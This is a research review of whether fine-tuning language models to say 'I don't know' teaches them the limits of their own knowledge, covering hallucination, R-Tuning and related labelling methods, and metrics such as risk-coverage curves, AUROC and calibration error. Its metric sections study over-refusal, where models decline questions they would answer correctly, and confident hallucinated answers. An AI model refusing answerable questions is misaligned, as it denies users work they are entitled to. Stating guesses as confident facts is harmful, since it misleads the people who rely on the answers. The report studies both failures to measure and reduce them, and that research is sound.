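# Does training a language model to refuse uncertain factual questions teach it what it does not know?

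## What does it mean for a language model to know what it does not know?

A large language model is a program that produces text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numerical weights until the program predicts the next word well across a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further on a much smaller collection, often questions paired with good replies, so that the program behaves like an assistant. When people ask it factual questions, some of its replies are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations.

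One remedy is to fine-tune the model to reply "I don't know" where it would probably be wrong. Many papers call this behaviour abstention, but refusal is the plainer word. Refusal training is any fine-tuning that teaches a model when to refuse. Researchers disagree about what this training changes. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the method, concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts that conclusion with results from another group, whose refusal training struggled to generalise across subject areas and models. Part of the difficulty is that "know" can mean several different things when applied to a program.

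### Facts in the weights

A language model working without search or documents can draw only on its weights. The facts it can recall this way are its parametric knowledge. Researchers mostly infer what a model knows by asking it questions, and it can know a fact to different degrees. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S model under ten different prompts, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. When asked who founded Science of Mind, a spiritual movement, the model always gave the correct name, Ernest Holmes, as its most likely answer. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, under some prompts and Belmopan under others. It gave Scott McGrew's correct occupation, journalist,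 only in the random samples. It never correctly placed Benedict in Hubbard County. Questions that the model never got right made up 36% of the collection.

A language model can answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and checked whether it could supply the fact by continuing the text or answering a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they did not work through intermediate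 steps first. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 percentage points worse.

A question is unknown to a model here if it has an answer that the model cannot give correctly, for whatever reason. A question that is unknown to one model can be trivial for another, and the wording also matters to some extent.

### Why a fluent answer comes out anyway

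Pretraining rewards plausible continuations. A model easily learns to put a date after "was born on" because millions of sentences do, but that pattern doesn't teach it the right date for a particular person. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that producing valid statements is at least as hard, statistically, as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A person's name gives no clue to which of 365 possible birthdays is right. In a simplified setting, the share of hallucinated answers is roughly equal to or higher than the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear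 many times in the training text.

The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained, but the behaviour persists after later training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an open-source model that was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can encourage a model to guess, because the person who writes the reply knows the fact or has looked it up, while the model may have no trace of it. *R-Tuning* argues that a model trained only on completed answers learns to complete an answer whether or not it knows one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the mechanism more exactly. When the weights hold no useful link between question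 and answer, training can still reduce the model's measured error by teaching it the general type of reply that such questions get, which they call a "blind guess". If those replies are all confident dates and place names, the model will later produce confident dates and place names for unfamiliar questions.

Experiments support this reasonably well. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S only on facts it did not know. Once it had memorised them, its accuracy was 55.8% on held-out questions that it had previously answered most reliably, compared with 95.6% when they stopped the same run early. Most of the damage therefore came with the memorising.

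Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran a test closer to how developers train assistants. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three versions of the same instruction data. The versions had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but differed in how many of the factual claims in the other replies the model could already recall. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. When the training replies contained only claims the model could recall, it refused 214 times, and evidence supported 52% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. When half the claims were beyond its recall, the model refused 13 times and the supported share fell to 40%. When all of them were, it refused 4 times. The test covered one model and one dataset, and the number of claims per reply also varied somewhat, but the same 302 refusals had almost no effect when the rest of the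 data required the model to state things it could not recall. The version trained only on recallable claims also produced far fewer supported claims in total than the half-and-half version.

Most tests of language models also encourage guessing, because they score a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often refuses.

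### Refusals that have other grounds

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to gaps in their knowledge, often in similar wording. Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for refusal by whether they lie in the question, the model or human values. A model may know a stranger's home address, for example, but refuse to give it out for reasons in the last group. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, call the grounds for refusing such a request normative and the grounds for refusing a question beyond the model's knowledge epistemic. This report does not cover refusals of harmful requests.

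Unanswerable questions cause more confusion, because researchers often use them to test self-knowledge. These are questions that nobody can answer correctly, such as questions about an invented animal or what people will eat in the year 3000. The best-known collection is SelfAware. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes it as containing 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 unanswerable ones, which include philosophical puzzles, matters of taste and guesses about the future. A model can recognize a philosophical puzzle without any information about its own memory, and a person who had never used the model could mark most of the unanswerable questions for refusal.

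A model can be good at recognising defective questions but poor at recognising its own limits. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to answer each question or say whether the problem lay in the question or in their own limits. They scored each kind of recognition from 0 to 100, penalising both misses and false alarms. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 at recognising defective questions and 4.0 at recognising its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. Some models had much closer scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4 with 74.2 and 67.4. The low scores also combine two faults, because a model loses marks both for guessing and for wrongly blaming the question. Even so, a good score on defective questions doesn't show that a model can recognise when it doesn't know an answer.

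### Self-knowledge as a pattern of behaviour

A workable definition has to refer to things an experimenter can observe. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says a model has this kind of self-knowledge to the extent that its probability of refusing a question rises with its probability of answering that question wrongly. The definition concerns the order of the refusal rates, not their size. Suppose a model would get three sets of questions wrong 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, and refuses them 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. It refuses much too rarely, but it still ranks the three sets perfectly by how likely it is to get them wrong.

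Calibration is a different property. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model can be calibrated without being able to tell which questions it is more likely to get right. If it is right half the time overall and reports 50% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which questions to refuse. The imaginary model in the last paragraph has the opposite problem, because it refuses questions in the right order but at the wrong rate. Pan and colleagues point out that the rate is generally easier to fix.

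Neither property implies awareness. We can test whether a thermostat responds to room temperature without deciding whether it has experiences. Here, "the model knows that it does not know" is shorthand for a statistical relation between the model's refusals and the errors it would have made by answering, which could be strong even in a system with no inner life.

By this definition, the number of refusals is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model that may refuse has an answer rate, the share of questions it answers, and a risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has lower risk, but the second might do just as well if it answered only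 the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. They also observe that withholding answers at random reduces the number of false statements without improving any decision. Even when risk falls at a fixed answer rate, the model may have become better at answering questions (its answering ability) rather than at identifying its own errors (its distinguishing ability). Only distinguishing ability is self-knowledge in the sense just defined. Failures of this ability include confident errors, in which a model gives a wrong answer with confidence, and over-refusals, in which it declines a question it would have answered correctly.

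### Three accounts of what refusal training does

Suppose, then, that a model refuses more after training and errs less when it answers. Three explanations fit.

Under the *self-knowledge hypothesis*, training either teaches the model a general sense of its own limits or exposes one it already had. Before training, the model's internal states may have carried information about likely errors that its behaviour did not show. In either case, training brings the ranking of questions by how readily the model refuses them closer to their ranking by how likely it is to get them wrong.

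On the *lower-bar hypothesis*, the ordering stays the same and the model needs less doubt before it refuses. Such a shift is easy to produce. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that average refusals in small open models rose from 20% to 91% after one line was added to the prompt, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Raising the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90% should then have increased refusals, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. The experiment involved no refusal training, but it shows that the refusal rate can rise sharply without a comparable gain in judgement.

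On the *question-difficulty hypothesis*, the model learns which questions look hard or unfamiliar, such as those involving little-known names, exact dates or niche subjects. This is useful because models tend to fail on such questions. But it is knowledge about questions, and would work equally well for predicting another model's errors.

Three questions show the difference. Imagine a model that, like PaLM 2-S, reliably knows who founded Science of Mind. It does not know Kalai's birthday, and gives a new date each time. The remaining question comes from SimpleQA and asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna, the famous Mexican general and president, was *vice*-president. Here, let us suppose, the model gives the same wrong years every time, with high confidence. In their pure forms the hypotheses predict:

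| What training changes | Science of Mind: obscure topic, model right | Kalai's birthday: obscure topic, model wrong and unsure | Santa Anna: famous subject, model wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Lower bar | answers | refuses | answers, unless the bar drops so far that it refuses nearly everything |
| Question difficulty | may refuse | refuses | answers |

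All three agree on the birthday, the kind of case papers often use as an illustration. The Santa Anna column is more demanding, and it depends on the model containing some trace of the error that training can use.

Testing on a new dataset distinguishes the hypotheses better. Suppose a model is trained on general trivia and tested on chemistry. If it has gained self-knowledge, it should still refuse the questions it would get wrong, however little they resemble trivia, and it should refuse more often on datasets that are harder for it. If training has only raised the confidence it needs before answering, it should also refuse more chemistry questions, but it should separate errors from correct answers no better than the original model does when that model's least confident answers are withheld until both models answer equally many questions. If the model has learned what hard trivia looks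 like, its refusals should match its errors only to the extent that the same cues mark hard chemistry questions. Those cues would probably also mark hard questions in a second trivia dataset, where the result would look just like self-knowledge.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They trained one copy to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and the other to give that answer equally often but to questions chosen at random. The first copy refused more as test questions became less familiar, while the second copy's refusals were unrelated to familiarity. So training a model to refuse does not by itself make it refuse the least familiar questions first; it matters which questions are paired with "I don't know" in training. This counts against the crudest form of the lower-bar hypothesis. But the test questions came from the same source as the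 training questions, and on such questions a model that had learned to recognize obscure trivia would refuse almost the same ones as a model that had learned the limits of its own knowledge. The experiment therefore does little to show which of the two the model learned.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its clearest gain came from a separate program that chose which answers to show on one trivia dataset, TriviaQA. The paper treats this as progress in selecting answers, with reliable refusal across datasets still to be demonstrated. More than one of the hypotheses could also be true at once. A single round of training could make a model much more willing to refuse, teach it some cues about obscure topics and slightly improve its use of its own uncertainty, in proportions that vary between models.

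## How are models trained by example to refuse uncertain questions?

Kang and colleagues found that the effect of refusal training depends on which questions are paired with a refusal, so anyone who trains a model by example has to choose those questions first. The technique is supervised fine-tuning, in which each question comes with the reply the model should give (the target). For most purposes a person can write the targets without testing the model, but here the right target depends on what that particular model can recall, so researchers test it first.

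### One round of R-Tuning

R-Tuning starts from an ordinary collection of questions with correct answers. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues ask the model each question once and check its answer against the correct one. For open questions, they look for the correct answer in the first few words of the output. For multiple-choice questions, they take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Questions the model gets right form the "certain" set, and the rest form the "uncertain" set.

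They then build the targets, each of which begins with the correct answer from the collection, even where the model got the question wrong. After the answer, they add the fixed prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.

The fine-tuning is standard. Given the question, the model predicts the rest of the text piece by piece. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to each correct piece. A correct piece with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3.0. Training changes the weights to reduce this loss. Zhang and colleagues compute the loss on the answer and the closing statement of certainty, but not on the question.

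The trained model first answers a new question. The researchers' program then adds the same prompt and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. If the model writes "unsure", its answer counts as a refusal. Because the model gives each completion a probability, researchers can also rank its answers from most to least certain.

### Adding doubt or removing the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler target, in which a refusal replaces the answer to every uncertain question. They took 16 refusal phrases from SelfAware, a dataset best known for its unanswerable questions. Several of these phrases describe the question rather than the model, such as "There is much debate" and "It is difficult to predict". When asked where the French architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, a model trained this way answered that it was impossible to know, although he died in Paris. The training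 examples had treated gaps in the model's memory as gaps in human knowledge.

The researchers preferred appending for other reasons. Replacement discards the correct answer to every uncertain question, and it produces a model that refuses without showing what it would have answered.

But appending "I am unsure" to the correct answers still trains the model to produce facts that it lacks or can't recall, since it has just failed these questions. Unexpected words produce the largest losses, so they also change the weights most. Gekhman and colleagues had found that memorising unknown facts damages a model's recall of known ones. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, saw something similar when they fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 8,000 trivia questions, about a quarter of which had answers it could hardly have known. They then tested it on 1,000 easy questions that the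 original model had all answered correctly. It got 87.7% right, compared with 95.9% when refusals replaced the unknown answers in training. They didn't add "I am unsure" after the unknown answers, so the test doesn't show whether those words would have reduced the damage.

In training, the appended statement of certainty always follows a correct answer. The model is therefore never trained on a wrong answer followed by "I am unsure", although it will need to produce that combination in use. It can learn when to say "unsure" from the question, or from how unexpected the correct answer was. The second clue largely disappears in use, because the model then chooses the answer itself.

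A more recent method keeps the appended form but limits the model's exposure to unfamiliar facts. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers to each training question and gives the question a weight of (5*s* + 1)/6, where *s* is the share of correct answers. The weight therefore ranges from 1/6 for questions the model never gets right to 1 for those it always gets right. The method adds a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer only if the model never gets the question right. When the token was placed before the answer instead, the model attached it to 15.6% of its correct answers on science exam questions, compared with 3.7% when the token came last. A plausible reason is that a model has more information to use once it has written its answer.

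The name "R-Tuning" now refers to training with either kind of target. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for training that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know", while *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* uses it for training that appends a sign of doubt. R-Tuning results from two papers may therefore come from models trained on quite different text.

### Sorting questions without an answer key

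In another variant, Zhang and colleagues sort the questions without checking any answers. They ask the model each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure how much the answers vary. They expect a remembered fact to come out the same each time and guesses to differ. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model was asked which conductor had married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. In three samples it named Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis, but the correct answer is Daniel Barenboim.

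The measure of variation is entropy:

*u* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the ten samples that gave answer *j*. Take another question from Yang and colleagues, which asks for the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. In their illustration the model gives the correct answer, Gimli, in three samples out of ten. Suppose that six of the others say Thorin Oakenshield, who belongs to *The Hobbit*, and one says Balin. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, so the entropy is about 0.90. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

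Zhang and colleagues then mark the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. If the median entropy is 0.7, the target for this question is "Gimli" followed by "I am unsure". If the median is 1.2, the target ends with "I am sure". The rule marks half of the questions as uncertain whether the model knows 10% or 90% of the answers.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Six votes for Gimli and three for Thorin would give the same 0.90. If all ten samples had been Thorin, the entropy would be zero and the question would go into the certain set. So would the question about Santa Anna's years as vice-president, because the imaginary model always gives the same wrong answer to it. Checking against an answer key would mark that question as uncertain, so the sorting rule determines whether any confident errors are marked as uncertain in the training data.

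An and colleagues point to later methods that sort by semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before counting them. Grouping them stops "Gimli" and "Gimli, son of Glóin" from counting as a disagreement, but it doesn't help with an error the model repeats every time.

### Grading the target by the share of correct answers

A single yes-or-no label discards most of the information in ten sampled answers. Yang and colleagues instead use the share of samples that are correct, in several ways. Their Absolute method counts a question as known if at least one of the ten samples is correct. It trains the model to give one of its own correct answers to known questions, which adds no new facts, and a fixed apology for being unable to answer the others. Their Confidence methods follow the same rule but put a statement of confidence before each known answer, either as a percentage or in words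 ranging from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain". Their Multisample method turns all ten samples into separate training examples, keeping the correct ones and replacing each wrong one with the apology.

The table shows how each procedure treats the Gimli question, assuming the model also answers "Thorin" when it responds only once.

| Procedure | Verdict | Target |
|---|---|---|
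| R-Tuning, appending | wrong on the single attempt | Gimli, then "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning, replacing | wrong on the single attempt | a refusal |
| R-Tuning, sorted by entropy | 0.90, compared with the median | Gimli, then "sure" or "unsure" |
| Absolute | known, since 3 in 10 is above the threshold | Gimli, with no sign of doubt |
| Confidence, with percentages | known, at 30% | "I'm only about 30% confident", then Gimli |
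| Multisample | ten separate verdicts | Gimli three times, a refusal seven times |
| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, if 2 of its 5 samples are correct | partly known | Gimli, at half weight |

Depending on the method, the same mix of right and wrong samples can lead to training on anything from a plain answer to a plain refusal. Absolute trains the model to answer a question that it would get wrong seven times in ten, because Yang and colleagues set the threshold low. They found that raising it made the model more reliable and more cautious. An and colleagues also tested a stricter version of R-Tuning that drops every question with both right and wrong samples, which would exclude the Gimli question. It drops them partly because a correct sample may be a lucky guess.

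Multisample also has a threshold, though nobody sets it directly. Cross-entropy loss on a repeated question is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the training data, here 30% for Gimli and 70% for the apology. A model that always gives its most likely reply would then refuse. It should switch to answering when about half the samples are correct, or somewhat more, since the apologies all open with the same words while the correct answers vary. This is consistent with the tests by Yang and colleagues, where Multisample was the most cautious of these methods.

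### A token that stands for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, teach refusal without any questions at all. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary to represent a lack of knowledge, and then continue pretraining on ordinary text. Normally the target at each step is simply the next word. Here, whenever the model's favourite prediction is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token. The part that moves is

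λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct word ÷ probability of the favourite word).

If the text reads "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives Germany a probability of 0.6 and France 0.3, λ is 0.25, and the target becomes 75% France and 25% "I don't know". If Germany has 0.8 and France 0.02, λ rises to 0.49. The researchers call λ an uncertainty factor, but it measures how far the correct word's probability falls below that of the model's top choice. A confident error therefore shifts more of the target to "I don't know" than a close call does, whereas sorting questions by entropy has the opposite effect.

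When the word the model rates most likely is correct, λ is zero and training penalises any probability the model puts on the new token. The ½ in the formula prevents the token from becoming a better prediction than the correct word. Without these safeguards, the models learned to put most of their probability on "I don't know" everywhere. Even with them, training broke down in the two smallest models, which have 70 million and 160 million weights.

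Ordinary text is imperfect for this kind of training because many sentences could continue in several sensible ways, so a model can guess the next word wrong even when it knows the relevant facts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the method to words such as names. When they tested the model on writing summaries, they had to ignore the token because it was so likely to appear somewhere in a longer text. SEAL, a method from 2025, applies a similar shift during fine-tuning on questions and answers, where a wrong prediction is more likely to involve a fact.

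### Labels for one model at one time

All these procedures base their labels on the model's own performance. Yang and colleagues note that their training data differ between base models because each model gets different questions right. So in principle the labels contain information about the particular model that a list of hard questions would lack.

But the training doesn't force the model to use that information, because the model can also reduce its loss by learning whatever features tend to go with the label "unsure". Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the questions they had sorted for their small models. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, its answers varied more on the questions LLaMA-7B had failed (an average entropy of 0.69) than on those LLaMA-7B had passed (0.48). Labels made for one model also picked out questions there on which a different, stronger model was less consistent,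 though the pattern didn't hold on every dataset.

Making the labels takes a lot of computation, though R-Tuning in its basic form needs only one answer per question. Yang and colleagues sampled 80,000 answers for their 8,000 questions, after a first pass to find equal numbers of questions that the model got right and wrong. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, one dataset of 8,000 training questions required 40,000 answers, each marked by a judging model four times the size of the trained one. Marking by exact word matching takes less computation but changes the labels. With that method, the model appeared never to know 40% of the science questions, compared with 14% when the judging model marked the answers. Cohen and colleagues avoid this labelling work, but they trained on a billion tokens of text, which they say many academic laboratories couldn't afford.

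The labels also go out of date, because they describe the model before fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-7B got 38% of the held-out ParaRel questions right before fine-tuning and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on similar questions, so at least a quarter of the questions went from wrong to right. The model can't have memorised those answers from the training set, so it had probably become better at recalling facts or giving them in the expected form. If the same happened with the training questions, many of their "unsure" labels were out of date by the end of the run. Appending makes this worse, because whenever the model learns an answer marked "unsure", the label becomes false.

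A developer could test the model again and write new labels after each round, but this would take the same amount of work each time. Cohen and colleagues' method is less affected by this problem because it calculates λ from the model's current predictions at every step.

### What developers have disclosed

Meta described its use of this kind of training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers wanted fine-tuning to make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. They took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. Llama 3 then answered each question several times without seeing the passage. It checked the answers against the passage for correctness and separately judged whether they were informative. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which the researchers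 added to the training data.

This procedure needs no human answer key, and it produces a refusal only when the model fails consistently, so the Gimli question would not have led to one. The questions come from the pretraining data, so the refusals cover facts that the model was trained on but couldn't produce. It may have stored some of these facts without being able to recall them. Meta's account of the method doesn't report how many refusals were used or any test of what they contributed.

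More recently, Anthropic has said on its Transparency Hub that an honest model should admit when it doesn't know an answer. It describes a test in which Claude models answer factual questions on 41 subjects without looking anything up, and each reply is marked as right, wrong or declined. On questions of this kind, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with about the same net score. A model could produce that result simply by needing less confidence before answering, whatever examples its developers had trained it on.

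## How can self-knowledge be measured apart from the refusal rate?

Most published scores, like Anthropic's totals for its Claude Mythos models, can change merely because a model becomes more or less willing to refuse. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 600 right. Two new versions of it each refuse 300 of those questions and answer the rest as before. The random refuser picks its 300 at random, so it gives up 180 correct answers and 120 wrong ones. The selective refuser picks 300 that include 225 the original model got wrong, so it gives up only 75 correct answers.

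| | Answers everything | Random refuser | Selective refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 420 | 525 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 280 | 175 |
| Refusals | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers among all questions) | 40% | 28% | 17.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 42% | 52.5% |
| Correct minus wrong | 20% | 14% | 35% |
| Risk (wrong answers among those given) | 40% | 40% | 25% |

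### Scores that improve without better judgement

Both versions refuse 30% of questions, so the refusal rate can't distinguish refusing at random from good judgement. Refusing at random lowers the hallucination rate from 40% to 28%, and refusing every question would lower it to zero. Overall accuracy has the opposite fault, since refusing can only lower it. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues trace both faults to how each metric scores a refusal. The hallucination rate treats a refusal like a correct answer, while overall accuracy treats it like a wrong one.

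Some researchers subtract the wrong answers from the correct ones, which scores a refusal halfway between the two. But when a model is wrong more often than right, refusing at random raises this score. In the example, the model is right more often than wrong, so the lottery lowers its score from 20% to 14%. If the questions were harder and the model got only 300 of them right, its score would be −40%, and refusing half the questions by lottery would raise it to −20%.

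Risk stays at 40% when refusals are chosen by lottery, but it can fall without any improvement in the model's judgement. The 300 questions that the selective refuser declined might be those on which the original model was already least confident. If so, the model only had to become willing to refuse them for risk to fall from 40% to 25%. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, criticise many claimed reductions in hallucinations for being only movements of this kind along an existing trade-off.

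Yang and colleagues designed scores that compare the model before and after training. The prudence score is the share of questions the trained model refuses among those it answered correctly neither before nor after training. The over-conservativeness score is the share it refuses among those it answered correctly before training. The honesty score is the average of prudence and (100% − over-conservativeness). The random refuser scores 30% on prudence, 30% on over-conservativeness and 50% on honesty. The selective refuser scores 56%, 12.5% and 72%.

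The honesty score improves on the simpler scores because a model that refuses nothing, everything or at random gets 50%. But it still depends on how often the model refuses. Suppose the selective refuser refused only 100 of the 300 questions it now refuses, and would have got 75 of those 100 wrong. Its honesty score would be 57%. Refusing the other 200 as well would raise the score to 72%, with no change in how the model ranked the questions.

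The two component scores are therefore more useful than their average. When Yang and colleagues only told a Llama 2 model that it could refuse, it reached 34% prudence and 12.5% over-conservativeness on held-out trivia. After they fine-tuned it on answers prefixed with a percentage of confidence, it reached 61% and 12.4%. Greater willingness to refuse would normally have raised both numbers, so the trained model was probably better than the prompted one at choosing which questions to refuse. The comparison between two of their training methods is less clear. Multisample had 68% prudence and 16% over-conservativeness, while the method that expressed confidence in words had 59% and 11%. Multisample has the higher honesty score, but it may just refuse more readily.

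Learning new facts can also raise prudence. Suppose that training taught the selective refuser the answers to 50 of the 175 questions it still got wrong. Those 50 would no longer count in the calculation, so prudence would rise from 56% (225 of 400) to 64% (225 of 350) even though the model refused no additional questions.

Newer scores have similar weaknesses. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, combine three measures into an "Epistemic Honesty Quotient", on which 14 models scored from 0.31 to 0.81. The first is the share of replies that refuse or hedge, and the second is the share that avoid flatly stating a falsehood. A model that refused every question would get full marks on both. This makes sense for questions about invented entities, but the test also includes questions about obscure true facts, and a model that knows one of these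 and states it plainly lowers its score on the first measure. The third assesses calibration, but only on answers the model states without hedging.

### Comparing models at the same answer rate

A fairer comparison holds the number of answers fixed. Suppose the original model attaches a confidence score to each of its 1,000 answers, and that the scores fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Wrong |
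|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Middle | 300 | 165 | 135 |
| Low | 300 | 75 | 225 |

If the model answers everything, its answer rate (or coverage) is 100% and its risk is 40%. If a separate program withholds the low-confidence answers, coverage falls to 70% and risk to 25%. If it withholds the middle group as well, coverage falls to 40% and risk to 10%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. If a lottery decided which answers to withhold, the curve would be a flat line at 40%. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, and a smaller area is better.

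Selective answering produces a curve of risk against the share of questions answered, but a model that has learned to refuse usually gives a single point. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the original model answers exactly as many questions as the trained one. Suppose the original model has 25% risk when both answer 70% of the questions. If the trained model's risk is also 25%, training has achieved nothing that a threshold could not. If its risk is 20%, training has improved the answers or the choice of which questions to refuse, but the comparison doesn't show which.

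AUROC measures the ordering without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. With 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones there are 240,000 such pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 166,725 of them, and the two are tied in the 53,550 pairs where both answers fall in the same group. The general formula is

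AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

For the original model this gives

AUROC = (166,725 + ½ × 53,550) ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.81

A model that only answers or refuses has in effect two levels of confidence. Calculating the AUROC from these two levels gives 0.72 for the selective refuser, the same as its honesty score. The two scores always match when training has not changed any answers, so the honesty score is an AUROC that uses only one threshold, which is why it changes with the threshold.

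Even with an AUROC of 0.81, a model that withholds its least confident answers can lose many correct ones, as Yona and colleagues show. They found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. They recommend showing the whole curve, because a single AUROC doesn't show how many correct answers are lost.

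### Why ranking and calibration can disagree

Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether the confidence numbers are right. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the model reports 90%, 55% and 25% confidence for the three groups, matching its accuracy, the ECE is zero. If it instead reports 99%, 90% and 80%, the gaps are 9, 35 and 55 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.55, or about 0.31. The model is now badly overconfident, but its answers are in the same order when ranked by confidence, so a program could still withhold the same 300.

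| Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 55%, 25% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 99%, 90%, 80% | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The model in the last row, which always reports 60%, is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out its likely errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. ECE also depends on where researchers draw the bins, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. The Brier score avoids the first problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. But the Brier score combines calibration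 with ranking. In the table, the overconfident model has a worse Brier score than the one that always reports 60%, although only the overconfident model can pick out its likely errors.

The same disagreement appears in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that models from several families separated right answers from wrong ones well but had high ECE. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not always the best at identifying correct answers. Pan and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B's confidence in three ways. All three had an AUROC above 0.91, but their ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

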